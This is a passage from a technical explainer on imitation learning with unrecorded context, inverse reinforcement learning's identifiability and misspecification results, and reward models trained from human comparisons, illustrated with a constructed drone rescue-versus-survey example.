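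Even when a diagram fails the test, imitation may still be possible if the data include an intermediate outcome through which the action has its whole effect on the reward. The learner can sometimes look for a policy that gives this outcome the same distribution as it had under the expert. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a synthetic task built from images of handwritten digits. They measured the L1 distance between the learner's and the expert's reward distributions, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Their method came within 0.06 of the expert, while cloning was 0.19 away. This approach probably wouldn't help the drone. A log of photographs taken and people found wouldn't be enough, because the mission determines what those outcomes are worth.

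### Extra inputs can make imitation worse

Zhang and colleagues show that recording everything and giving it all to the learner can make imitation worse. In a second driving example, the learner can also see whether a car in the left lane is braking. That car brakes partly because of the hidden tail light and partly because of the weather, and the weather also affects the reward.

The human driver in this example responds to the tail light and ignores the weather. But the driver's speed correlates with the left car's braking in the data, because both respond to the tail light. A clone that receives the braking as an input learns to use it. Because the braking also varies with the weather, the clone's speed does too, unlike the human's. With only the front car's speed as input, the clone's reward distribution was 0.0018 from the human's. With the braking added, the distance was 0.2937. The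 data were simulated from a diagram chosen to produce the effect, so they show that the problem exists but not how often it occurs on real roads.

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a related failure that can occur even when no relevant variable is missing. As Tennenholtz and colleagues summarise it, the learner observes the relevant variables along with nuisance variables, doesn't know which of them cause the expert's actions, and learns correlations that no longer hold when it is used. For example, a camera might film both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a clone may learn to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself, it never starts braking, because the light comes on only after it brakes.

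Removing the dashboard light from the input would fix that clone, but the drone needs an input added. A developer can't use prediction accuracy on recorded data to decide which change to make, because including either the dashboard light or a mission column would raise accuracy.

### If the learner can see the mission when it acts

Suppose the drone does receive its mission before each flight, and only the old record lacks it. Tennenholtz and colleagues study this kind of setting. Their expert acted optimally, and the learner can also practise in the real environment but receives no reward there.

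Their method compares *occupancies*. A policy's occupancy is how often it visits each state and takes each action there, averaged over contexts. The *ambiguity set* contains every deterministic policy (one that never randomises) whose occupancy matches the expert's. For the drone there are only four deterministic policies to check:

| Policy | Share of short flights | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Short on rescues, long on surveys | 40% | 4.6 |
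| Always short | 100% | 4.0 |
| Always long | 0% | 0.6 |
| Long on rescues, short on surveys | 60% | 0 |

In the record, 40% of flights are short, and only the first policy reproduces that share. So a drone can recover the pilots' policy exactly from a record that omits their missions, if it is given its own missions and the information that the mix hasn't changed since the record was made. Plain cloning wouldn't find this policy, because flying short at random 40% of the time fits the record just as well. The restriction to deterministic policies rules out that random policy.

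This success depends on the proportion of rescue missions. If half the missions had been rescues, the first and last policies would both fly short half the time, so both would be in the ambiguity set, even though one is the best possible policy and the other earns nothing. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow the set further without more information, because each policy in it is optimal for some reward function. They suggest hedging by drawing a policy at random from the set for each episode. In the half-and-half case, this would earn 2.75 on average, half of the 5.5 that the best policy earns.

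The problem is harder when the mix of contexts in the recorded demonstrations may differ from the mix in use. The paper's second theorem covers problems with at least as many contexts as actions, where the context affects the reward but not how actions change the state. In every such problem, there are two expert policies, with two context mixes, that produce identical records. Each policy is optimal under one reward function and the worst possible under another. The learner therefore can't tell from the data whether the policy it is copying is optimal or the worst possible.

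In the drone example, a record with 40% short flights has two equally good explanations. Either pilots took the short route on rescues, and 40% of missions were rescues, or they took it on surveys, and 60% of missions were rescues and 40% surveys. If the first explanation is true but the drone learns the second, it will take the wrong route on every flight. As in the earlier proof with two worlds, collecting more of the same record doesn't help distinguish them.

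The theorem allows a shift of any size, but a developer often knows something about how large the shift could be. The two readings can be confused only if the odds of a rescue were 1.5 to 1 in the record and are 2 to 3 in use, which differ by a factor of 2.25. A developer who can rule out a shift that large can rule out the disastrous reading. Tennenholtz and colleagues also give a general result for bounded shifts, but it is loose. If the odds can differ by a factor of up to Γ, they keep every policy whose occupancy is within Γ − 1 of the expert's, which excludes nothing once Γ exceeds 2.

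Their third theorem shows that if the reward doesn't depend on the context, and every context in use also occurs in the record, then every policy in the ambiguity set is optimal. A policy's value is the sum over states and actions of occupancy times reward, so when the reward doesn't depend on the context, policies with equal occupancies have equal values. They tested this in a simulated 15-by-15 grid of rooms, where the agent earns +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for hitting a mine. Hiding the wall positions from the expert data and then changing how the walls were distributed made little difference to the result. Walls affect the route the agent has to take, but it could see them when it acted, and they didn't change its reward.

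Between these extremes, if some context-free reward is always within ε of the true one, matching the expert loses at most 2ε. For the drone, the short route is worth either 10 or 0, so ε is 5 and the loss is at most 10. This bound is uninformative because the best policy achieves 4.6.

### Experiments with shifted contexts

Tennenholtz and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the theorem, using a simulated recommender system in which each user had 20 hidden features. The learner imitated 100 expert trajectories without receiving any reward. They then shifted the user population away from the one the expert had served. The full shift mirrored the original population, raising the average of the first feature from 0.27 to 0.71 and lowering the average of the last by the same amount.

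The learner reached an optimal score with no shift, and its score fell as the shift grew. At full shift it had learned a catastrophic policy while still appearing successful on its own training measure. The results are averages over five runs. Tennenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that neither population is necessarily realistic. A complete mirror image is also about as severe a shift as one could design.

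They also simulated robots that feed, dress, bathe and give drinks to disabled patients. The hidden context included the patient's build, impairment and preferences about touch. In one shifted population, the share of patients with a tremor went from 20% to 70%, and the share of men from 30% to 80%. The shift strongly reduced success at feeding, drinking and dressing, and without a correction for it, the robot did not learn to dress patients well.

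These robots received an occasional reward as well as the expert data, so the experiment isn't pure imitation. With that reward, expert data helped in all four tasks compared with learning from reward alone, even under the shift. Tennenholtz and colleagues improved on this in several tasks by reweighting whole expert trajectories until their mix resembled the robot's own experience. They prove that a version of this method converges to an optimal policy under any shift, if the record covers the contexts in use. The proof doesn't cover whether expert data speeds up learning, which only the experiments address.

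### Working out the context along the way

A learner that never receives the context may still be able to infer it during an episode. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies learners whose input is the whole history of the episode so far. Its key distinction is between offline cloning, which trains only on the expert's recorded histories, and interactive imitation, which also trains on histories the learner itself has produced.

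Their simplest test is a row of five levers, called arms, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner isn't told, but after each pull it gets a signal indicating whether that arm was correct, and the signal is sometimes wrong. A sensible learner would try the arms and settle on the one that gets the best signals.

The offline clone often fails to find the correct arm. It picks an arm at random and keeps pulling it, so even after 2,000 pulls it is on the correct arm in only one episode out of five. In the expert's records, the arm pulled earlier in an episode is nearly always the correct one, so the clone learns to treat past pulls as strong evidence of which arm is correct. That inference is sound when the expert chose the pulls, but once the clone is in control, it treats its own first guess as if the expert had made it.

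Invented error rates illustrate how strong the effect is. Suppose the expert errs 10% of the time, spread evenly over the four wrong arms, and the signal is inaccurate 20% of the time. The expert pulls the correct arm with probability 0.9 and any particular wrong arm with probability 0.025, so one pull counts 36 to 1 in favour of that arm over any other. A "wrong" signal counts 4 to 1 against it. A pull followed by a "wrong" signal therefore still multiplies the odds in favour of the arm by 9, and the clone grows more confident each time it fails.

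If the clone keeps pulling the same incorrect arm, the signals can correct it only when they are wrong less than about 2% of the time. If the expert errs half the time, the limit rises to about 13%, because the actions of an expert who errs more often are weaker evidence. This fits Swamy and colleagues' finding that small changes in the error rates switched the offline clone abruptly from success to failure, and that noisier experts widened the range in which it succeeded. The interactive learner, which relies on the signals and does not treat its own pulls as evidence, matched the expert wherever the signals carried any information.

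Swamy and colleagues call this repetition *latching* and note that engineers have reported it in self-driving research for steering, braking and acceleration. The lever problem comes from Ortega and colleagues (2021), who called the behaviour "self-delusion" in sequence models, which include language models.

In interactive imitation, the learner's average reward is guaranteed to approach the expert's as the episode gets longer, provided that the history eventually contains what the learner needs to know about the context and that early mistakes are recoverable. If the learner keeps making some errors, its average reward falls below the expert's by at most its long-run error rate times the reward lost in recovering from a mistake.

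For offline cloning, the corresponding bound adds up all the errors made during the episode, and this sum can be large even when the error rate falls to zero. Swamy and colleagues prove this using the example of a learner on a cliff. If the learner steps off with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on, its error rate shrinks towards zero, but its chance of still being on the cliff after T steps is 1/(T + 1), so it almost certainly falls eventually. They present this as something that can happen offline, but cloning does match the expert on many standard benchmarks, where nothing is hidden.

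They also ran two simulated walking robots that had to move at a target speed, which changed between episodes. The expert knew the target. In one task the learner saw only whether it was above or below the target, and in the other it saw nothing about the target until step 200. Cloning did worse when given the last five steps of history than when given only the current state. DAgger, an interactive method in which the expert says what it would have done in the situations the learner reached, did not get sharply worse with history, and history eventually helped it predict the expert's actions.

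Both methods started with 25 expert trajectories and had the same computing budget, over four runs. But DAgger also received the expert's answers on nine further rounds of 20 or 25 trajectories, so part of its advantage may come from having more expert data. The lever problem is better evidence for the explanation because its two learners differed only in how they treated their own past actions.

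The drone in the constructed example can't use any of this, because it makes one choice per flight, at launch, before there is any history. If it chose a route on each of 50 legs and heard radio traffic in between, it might work out the mission after a few legs. A wrong first leg would then do little harm on a survey but could make a rescue flight worthless. A low average error over a long episode is weak evidence of good performance if the early mistakes are the ones that matter. Context that changes at every step is also a problem, because what the learner inferred at the previous step no longer applies.

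### Learners that cannot do what the expert did

Interaction with the environment also helps with a broader problem. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) considers learners that, for whatever reason, can't reproduce the expert's behaviour. For example, a self-driving car may be unable to read a traffic officer's hand gestures, and a robot may have shorter limbs than the person it copies. Such a learner is bound to make some mistakes and has to find out which ones are serious, but records of an expert who never made them contain little information about this.

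Their algorithm alternates between two steps. One looks for a reward function under which the expert does better than the learner, and the other improves the learner under that reward. With unlimited expert data, the learner's shortfall over an episode of H steps is at most

H × ε_Π + H² × ε + H × √(ln |R| / n)

The second term comes from imperfect policy training, and the third shrinks with the number of rounds n (|R| is the number of candidate reward functions). More computation reduces both, but not the first term, which measures how far the learner's available policies fall short of the best possible improvement in the states the expert visits. This term grows in proportion to H, so errors need not compound over the episode even when the learner cannot copy the expert. Some such condition is unavoidable, because in the worst case even a learner that can query the expert needs a number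 of queries that grows exponentially with H.

The algorithm's practical contribution is to choose where the learner starts practising. Earlier methods saved time by starting practice from states in the expert's demonstrations, but this wastes effort if the learner could never have reached those states. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues instead start practice from states visited by a policy the learner is able to carry out. In a simulated maze where a barrier blocked the expert's path, theirs was the only interactive method that found another way to a goal. In tasks where the learner's limbs differed in length from the expert's, it learned faster than a standard interactive method, and cloning did poorly throughout. In these main experiments, however, the starting states came from the best policy the learner was capable of, which a developer would not normally have.

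The algorithm would not detect the cloned drone's mistake, because it compares the learner with the expert only under rewards that depend on recorded states and actions. A drone that takes the short route 40% of the time matches the pilots under every such reward, because it takes each route as often as they did. The measured gap is zero and training stops, although the drone loses 2.64 per flight. Detecting the loss would require a reward that depends on the mission, but the pilots' score under such a reward can't be computed because nobody recorded the missions.

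## What can inverse reinforcement learning recover from behaviour?

In the constructed drone example, where the flight record omits the mission, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) finds a reward that slightly favours the long route. A drone that maximises this reward always takes that route and earns 0.6 per flight, less than the 1.96 it would earn by copying the pilots.

### How maximum-entropy IRL fits a reward

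A popular form of the method, maximum-entropy IRL, assumes that demonstrators pursue reward while also acting as randomly as possible (entropy is a measure of randomness). Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, treat it as a maximum-likelihood problem. An algorithm can solve it in four steps:

1. Guess the parameters θ of a reward function r(s, a; θ).
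2. Work out how a noisily rational person would act under that reward. To do this, give each action a value Q that counts both its immediate reward and what it leads to:

   Q(s, a) = r(s, a; θ) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

   V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

The first sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the second over the actions. The discount rate γ is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The person takes each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a).
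3. Average −ln of the probability that this predicted policy gives to each recorded action.
4. Adjust θ to lower that average, and repeat until it stops falling.

A drone flight involves only one choice, so nothing follows it and Q is simply the reward. The model then reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, where d is the reward for the long route minus the reward for the short one:

P(long) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

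When d increases slightly, the average log-likelihood changes at a rate of 0.6 − P(long), the recorded share of long flights minus the predicted share. If the algorithm starts at d = 0, it predicts 50% long flights and raises d. It stops when the prediction reaches 60%, at

d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The true gap is 1 on surveys and −10 on rescues, which averages −3.4 over the missions. With the rationality parameter β set to 1, the fitted gap is 0.41, which matches none of these and has the opposite sign from the average. Any other positive β would rescale the fitted gap to 0.41/β without changing its sign. More flights would only make the estimate more precise.

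A drone that samples its routes from the fitted model takes the long route 60% of the time, as the cloned policy does. But people usually use IRL to get a reward to maximise, because maximising it can avoid repeating the demonstrators' mistakes. Under the fitted model, the 40% of flights that took the short route are mistakes, although they were the most valuable flights in the record.

### What the missing mission is responsible for

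IRL can fail because several rewards explain the same behaviour, because its model of how people choose is wrong, or because the behaviour served several objectives and no single reward explains it. Adding the mission to the drone's record shows how much of the failure comes from having several objectives. IRL then fits a separate gap for each mission, and both have the right sign. A drone given its mission can maximise these rewards and earn the full 4.6.

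The sizes of the gaps are still wrong. The pilots never choose the worse route, so the fitted gaps grow without limit and contain no information about the stakes. If the pilots followed the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the true gaps of 10 and 1 could be recovered from their error rates. However, such a pilot would take the long route on only about one rescue in 22,000, so a record of a few thousand rescues would probably contain no errors from which to estimate the larger gap.

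With longer flights, a developer could at least tell that the record mixes objectives. Suppose each flight had ten legs, and the pilots took the short option on every leg of a rescue and the long option on every leg of a survey. A single noisy reward that produces short legs 40% of the time would predict ten short legs in a row about once in 10,000 flights, but they would appear in 40% of the recorded flights. The developer could then fit two rewards instead of one, but still couldn't tell which mission matters more.

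### When several rewards explain the same behaviour

People can have different reasons for doing the same thing, so behaviour often leaves the reward ambiguous even when the behavioural model is correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a reward partially identifiable.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

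- **Scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping** pays the agent for entering a state and charges it for leaving, so that the payments cancel along any path, apart from a constant set by the starting state.
- **Redistribution** moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

If people choose as the Boltzmann or maximum-entropy model assumes, their behaviour determines the reward function up to shaping and redistribution, so IRL ranks every policy correctly. A model that assumes perfect choices leaves more of the reward undetermined, because a person who always takes the best action never shows how the other actions compare.

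The harmless ambiguities can become harmful when the environment changes. In a separate constructed case, the short route ends in a safe arrival nine times in ten and a crash otherwise, while the long route is always worth 1. One possible reward gives 10 for an arrival and −90 for a crash. Another gives 0 for both. The short route averages 0 under either reward, so a pilot would take the long route under both. If a sturdier drone cuts the chance of a crash to 1%, the short route averages 9 under the first reward and still 0 under the second, so the short route is now better under the first reward but not the second.

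Skalse and Abate conclude that no standard behavioural model can guarantee a reward that remains correct under every change in the environment's dynamics or the discount rate. Changing where episodes start does not make the reward incorrect.

### What several environments can identify

Watching the same pilot fly both drones would remove the ambiguity. Suppose the pilot follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and the first reward is the true one. The pilot takes the short route 27% of the time with the old drone and 99.97% of the time with the new one. Since the long route is worth 1, these shares imply that the short route is worth 0 with the old drone and 9 with the new one. If x is the value of an arrival and y the value of a crash, then

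0.9x + 0.1y = 0

0.99x + 0.01y = 9

The only solution is x = 10 and y = −90.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a general version of this result by Amin and Singh (2016), in which observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of dynamics removes all ambiguity about the reward except its scale and zero point. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues (2021) with showing that observing maximum-entropy demonstrators in several environments also reduces the ambiguity.

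This only works if the person wants the same things in each environment. Suppose the pilots use the old drone for surveys and the new one for rescues. A crash is always worth −20, but an arrival is worth 2 on a survey and 10 on a rescue. The short route then averages −0.2 on surveys and 9.7 on rescues. An algorithm that assumes a single reward again solves two equations for two unknowns, and gets 10.8 for an arrival and −99.2 for a crash. These values fit both averages exactly, even though the crash penalty is about five times its true size.

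If someone then sends the old drone on a rescue, it scores the short route at −0.2 and takes the long one, which is worth 1, when the short route would have been worth 7. To tell a change in the drone from a change in what people want, the developer needs flights by both drones on both kinds of mission, with each flight's mission recorded.

### People who don't choose as the model assumes

These calculations assumed that the algorithm knew how the pilots' choices followed from what they wanted. *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) shows what can happen when this assumption is wrong. In its simulation, a person called Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last one. After six days, an IRL model that assumes noisy rationality assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, because a rational person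 would do it on the first day or never. When she finally does it, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate future, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

Accurate predictions don't rule out such errors. In another of their examples, someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work correctly predicts their behaviour on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal could predict less accurately if it had a few minor errors about how the work leads to it.

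Steinhardt and Evans also warn that a sensible plan can look irrational if the person has information that the model assumes they lack. This happened with the drone's pilots, whose rescue flights looked like noise because the model's inputs didn't include the mission.

Researchers have built IRL methods that allow for particular biases, including hyperbolic discounting and sensitivity to risk. They have to know about a bias before they can add it to the model, so it would be convenient if an algorithm could learn from the same behaviour both how people plan and what they want.

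### Can simplicity separate what people want from how they plan?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations aren't enough to recover a person's reward. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The pair fits the person's behaviour π if p(R) = π. They assume the learner knows the person's policy and environment perfectly, so further observation couldn't help.

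Three strange pairs fit any behaviour at all:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions that π contains, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so a program for any planner-reward pair that fits the policy can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each of the three strange pairs can be produced by adding a few instructions to that program, so all three are about as simple as any fitting pair can be.

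Their second argument starts from the true pair and reverses the signs of both parts. The new pair describes a person who wants the opposite of what the real person wants, but plans so badly that they behave identically. Reversing two signs takes very few instructions, so this pair is about as simple as the true one. In the drone example, it describes pilots who want rescues to fail but always choose actions that work against that goal.

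Both arguments depend on the programming language being "reasonable", meaning that it can express operations such as negation briefly. In a language designed to encode the true pair as a single character, the conclusion would be false. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the strange ones, because a full account of a person must specify the size of every bias. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They give qualitative arguments for this but don't prove it. The sign-reversal argument doesn't depend on this conjecture, because simplicity gives no reason to prefer one of two equally simple pairs.

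A follow-up essay, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, considers theories that no data can distinguish, as with Worlds A and B. In physics, the choice between such theories makes no practical difference, since they give the same predictions. But it matters for a machine that acts on an inferred reward, because what the machine should do depends on whether the pilots want the rescue to succeed.

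The modest assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones rules out that the pilots want rescues to fail or are indifferent to whether they do. It doesn't rule out that the pilots want to do exactly what they do, because someone with that goal would be perfectly rational. Ruling that out requires a further assumption, such as that people care about results rather than about the actions themselves. Without it, IRL would copy people's behaviour, including their mistakes.

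Armstrong and Mindermann largely accept this reply. They hope that a learner given minimal assumptions can infer the rest from enough data, and they point out that people often agree about what others want, which suggests that people share such assumptions. Their result shows that some assumptions must come from outside the data, but not how accurate those assumptions must be.

### How accurate does the behavioural model need to be?

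Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors the standard behavioural models are robust to. IRL with the Boltzmann model identifies the best policies if the real demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. It ranks all policies correctly only if the only error is in β. A model that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any error. The maximum-entropy model ranks all policies correctly only if the only error is in the weight it gives to randomness.

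The assumption that a demonstrator takes the best actions most often is modest, and every drone pilot satisfies it on every mission. (The pilots never take the worse route, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to cope with that.) The combined record doesn't satisfy it, because the pilots take the long route most often and the best context-blind route is the short one.

This analysis treats two rewards as either equivalent or not, however close they are. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between them. It removes the effects of shaping and redistribution, rescales both rewards to the same size and compares what is left. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

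On this measure, no continuous behavioural model can guarantee that a small change in observed behaviour causes only a small error in the reward. With β = 1, a reward gap of 0.01 produces 50.25% long flights if it favours the long route and 49.75% if it favours the short one. A shift of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred ranking, which is the largest possible error.

This error would reduce the drone's reward by only 0.01 per flight, but the measure does not account for how much is at stake. The loss would be larger if people's choices were noisier than the model assumes, because pilots with β = 0.001 would also fly long 50.25% of the time if the true gap were 10.

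The discount rate is another source of error. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong rate would lead to a reward with similar policies. Their 2024 paper shows that this isn't guaranteed, however small the difference. For example, suppose a reward pays 950 for entering a waypoint and charges 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For a person with a discount rate of 0.95, the two payments cancel:

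950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0

For a machine that uses 0.96, the payments are worth −10, so it avoids the waypoint. The person's behaviour doesn't reveal these payments, and they could be any size. Multiplying them by a thousand turns −10 into −10,000. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in what the algorithm assumes about the environment's dynamics. They suggest that restricting the rewards an algorithm considers might help, as long as the true reward remains among them.

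### A more encouraging result

Hong and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they also start with a negative result. They measure error in the behavioural model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between people's real choices and the model's predictions, and error in the reward by the squared distance between its true and inferred parameters. When actions are continuous, any dataset and any assumed model are compatible with a demonstrator whose choices are arbitrarily close to the model's predictions, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

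Their construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities at exactly the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since real biases aren't aimed at whichever actions happen to end up in a dataset. They then show that, averaged over possible datasets,

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the real and assumed choices

Improving the behavioural model therefore lowers the bound on the reward error proportionally. The bound requires *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, a plot of the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter must bend downwards everywhere, by at least a fixed amount c. So if an action becomes less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

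The bound can also be very loose when the condition holds. For the drone's two routes under the Boltzmann model, the amount of bending is P(long) × P(short). If the gap can't exceed 1 in either direction, c is about 0.2 and the factor 2/c is about 10. If the gap can reach 10, the factor is about 44,000.

The catastrophic case did not appear in their experiments, where small errors in the behavioural model led to small errors in the inferred reward. In small grid worlds, the demonstrators either underestimated how often they would slip or gave too little weight to future rewards. In a simulated moon-landing game, they either misjudged the effect of their engines or were still learning to fly.

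Hong and colleagues also collected flights from ten people, who tended to crash because they didn't properly account for gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these flights and used it as the human demonstrator. The inferred reward improved as they moved the assumed model of the human closer to this policy.

This is good evidence that ordinary biases don't have to ruin the inference, but the tasks were easy in that the only unknown was a single number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. The human data also came from people who were all trying to do the same thing.

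### Why the two analyses disagree

The two sets of results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that exactly one set of reward parameters fits the data best. The second assumption excludes rewards that behaviour can't reveal, such as the 950 and 1,000 at the waypoint. They can therefore show that the harm from a wrong discount rate is at most proportional to the size of the error. Skalse and Abate allow any reward and find no such limit. Hong and colleagues also average over datasets and require log-concavity for their positive result, whereas Skalse and Abate seek a guarantee that covers every possible reward.

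They also measure the reward error differently. Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can have very similar parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders, as with the gaps of 0.01 and −0.01. The results of Hong and colleagues are probably the better guide for a developer estimating one or two numbers in a familiar task. Skalse and Abate's warning matters more for a flexible reward function that a system will use in new environments.

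Both analyses assume that the demonstrator has one true reward. To apply the bound to the drone's record anyway, we could treat the average gap of −3.4 as the true reward and the combined pilots as a single person. The Boltzmann model then predicts that 3% of flights are long, but 60% of the flights in the record are long. The divergence between the record and this prediction is 1.40, compared with 0.02 between the record and a coin flip. Omitting the mission is therefore equivalent to a large error in the behavioural model, so evidence that small errors are harmless doesn't apply to it.

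### Options the person didn't have

IRL also has to assume which options people were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

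Something similar could happen with the drone. Suppose other aircraft close the short route on half of all rescues, and the record doesn't include these closures. The share of short flights falls from 40% to 20%, and the fitted gap in favour of the long route rises from 0.41 to ln 4, or about 1.39. IRL therefore infers a stronger preference for the long route, although nobody's wishes have changed.

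Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person chose the best path from one set of options, and a robot inferred the reward on the assumption that the person had chosen from another set. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew the real options:

| Best path open to the person? | Robot's assumed options | Mean regret | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
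| Yes | Some real options missing, some false ones added | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| No | All real options, plus false ones | 0.228 | 1.64 |
| No | Some real options missing, some false ones added | 2.059 | 24.73 |

In the last row, the person's choice can be the worst path in the robot's assumed set. For example, a person with only two bad paths available picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot leaves out the other bad path and assumes that several better ones were available, it concludes that the person wanted a long path with a lot of lava, and it pursues the opposite of the true reward. The median regret was zero in every row, so the high average comes from a few very bad runs out of 24.

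Some errors of this kind do no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same path from either set and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other. This is because swapping the two sets turns any loss into an equal gain. They suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst case less likely. However, they mostly drew the sets at random, and the options real people overlook aren't random. When their simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, the robot's regret was 0.67.

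### Learning how behaviour relates to reward

Supervised reward inference, a 2025 proposal, replaces the hand-written behavioural model with examples. A developer collects behaviour for which the true reward is known and trains a model to predict the reward from it. The model can then learn patterns such as procrastination or overlooking options without anyone having to describe them. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that this approach had significant practical difficulties.

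This approach would work for the drone if the examples came with the right labels. Suppose each training flight came with the true values of both routes on that mission. The pilots fly short only on rescues, so the model would learn that a short flight indicates a gap of 10 in favour of the short route, and a long flight a gap of 1 in favour of the long route. Averaged over the record, this gives

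0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4

in favour of the short route, so the drone would fly short. The information about the stakes comes entirely from the labels. In World B, where the stakes are swapped but the pilots fly in exactly the same way, the same model would again recommend the short route, and it would be wrong.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers also applied IRL to language models. The text so far can serve as the state, and the next word or the whole reply as the action. Adding a word to a text has only one possible result, so the algorithm can't be wrong about the dynamics. But it becomes harder to identify which options the person considered. A person writing a reply considers a few phrasings, but an IRL model that treats every possible reply as an option will infer that the writer rejected all the others.

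Hidden context has the same effect on text as on flights. Suppose most of the recorded answers to a medical question were written for patients and the rest for doctors, but none are labelled. IRL would favour the version for patients, regardless of how much harm the wrong version might do to either group.

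## What does a reward model learned from human comparisons average over?

A reward model learned from comparisons averages over the circumstances in which the raters judged. Its scores reflect how often raters prefer an option rather than how much is at stake, so it may rank an option first because the option is slightly better most of the time. In the constructed drone example, careful raters prefer the long route on the 60% of missions that are surveys, so the model scores the long route higher. Mistakes by the raters can improve this ranking by reversing it.

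### From comparisons to a policy

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model. Liu and colleagues describe replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a reply y to a prompt x. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second stage trains the policy π to earn a high score without moving far from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it was before this stage. It maximises

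average of r(x, y) − τ × D(π ‖ π_ref)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy might exploit errors in the reward model. If the policy can take any form, the solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / τ)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this formula in reverse. Any policy is the solution for some reward, and for two replies a and b that reward must satisfy

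r(a) − r(b) = τ ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − τ ln(π(b)/π_ref(b))

Substituting the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each recorded choice in terms of the policy. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

Suppose the drone's reference policy picks each route half the time. Noise-free raters prefer the long route in 60% of comparisons, so the fitted gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, the same gap that inverse reinforcement learning gives when fitted to the flight record. With τ = 1, a drone trained by either method takes the long route 60% of the time, for a value of 1.96. With τ = 0.1, the odds of taking the long route rise from 1.5:1 to about 58:1, and the value falls to 0.66.

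### What raters' mistakes reveal

Now let the raters err as the Boltzmann model says, with β = 1. As before, they almost never choose the wrong route on a rescue but do so on 27% of surveys, so

P(long) ≈ 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.73 ≈ 0.44

The long route now wins only 44% of comparisons, and the fitted gap is 0.25 in favour of the short route, because mistakes on surveys count in the short route's favour. Of 100 survey comparisons, 73 favour the long route and 27 the short one, a margin of 46. All of 100 rescue comparisons favour the short route, a margin of 100, so a rescue comparison counts about 2.2 times as much as a survey comparison.

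A preference ten times as strong should count ten times as much toward average utility, but vote totals don't weight it that way. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang explain why in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). If the probability of choosing an option rose linearly with its utility, the totals would give average utility exactly. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability levels off as the difference in utility between the options grows, so the totals reflect only part of a strong preference.

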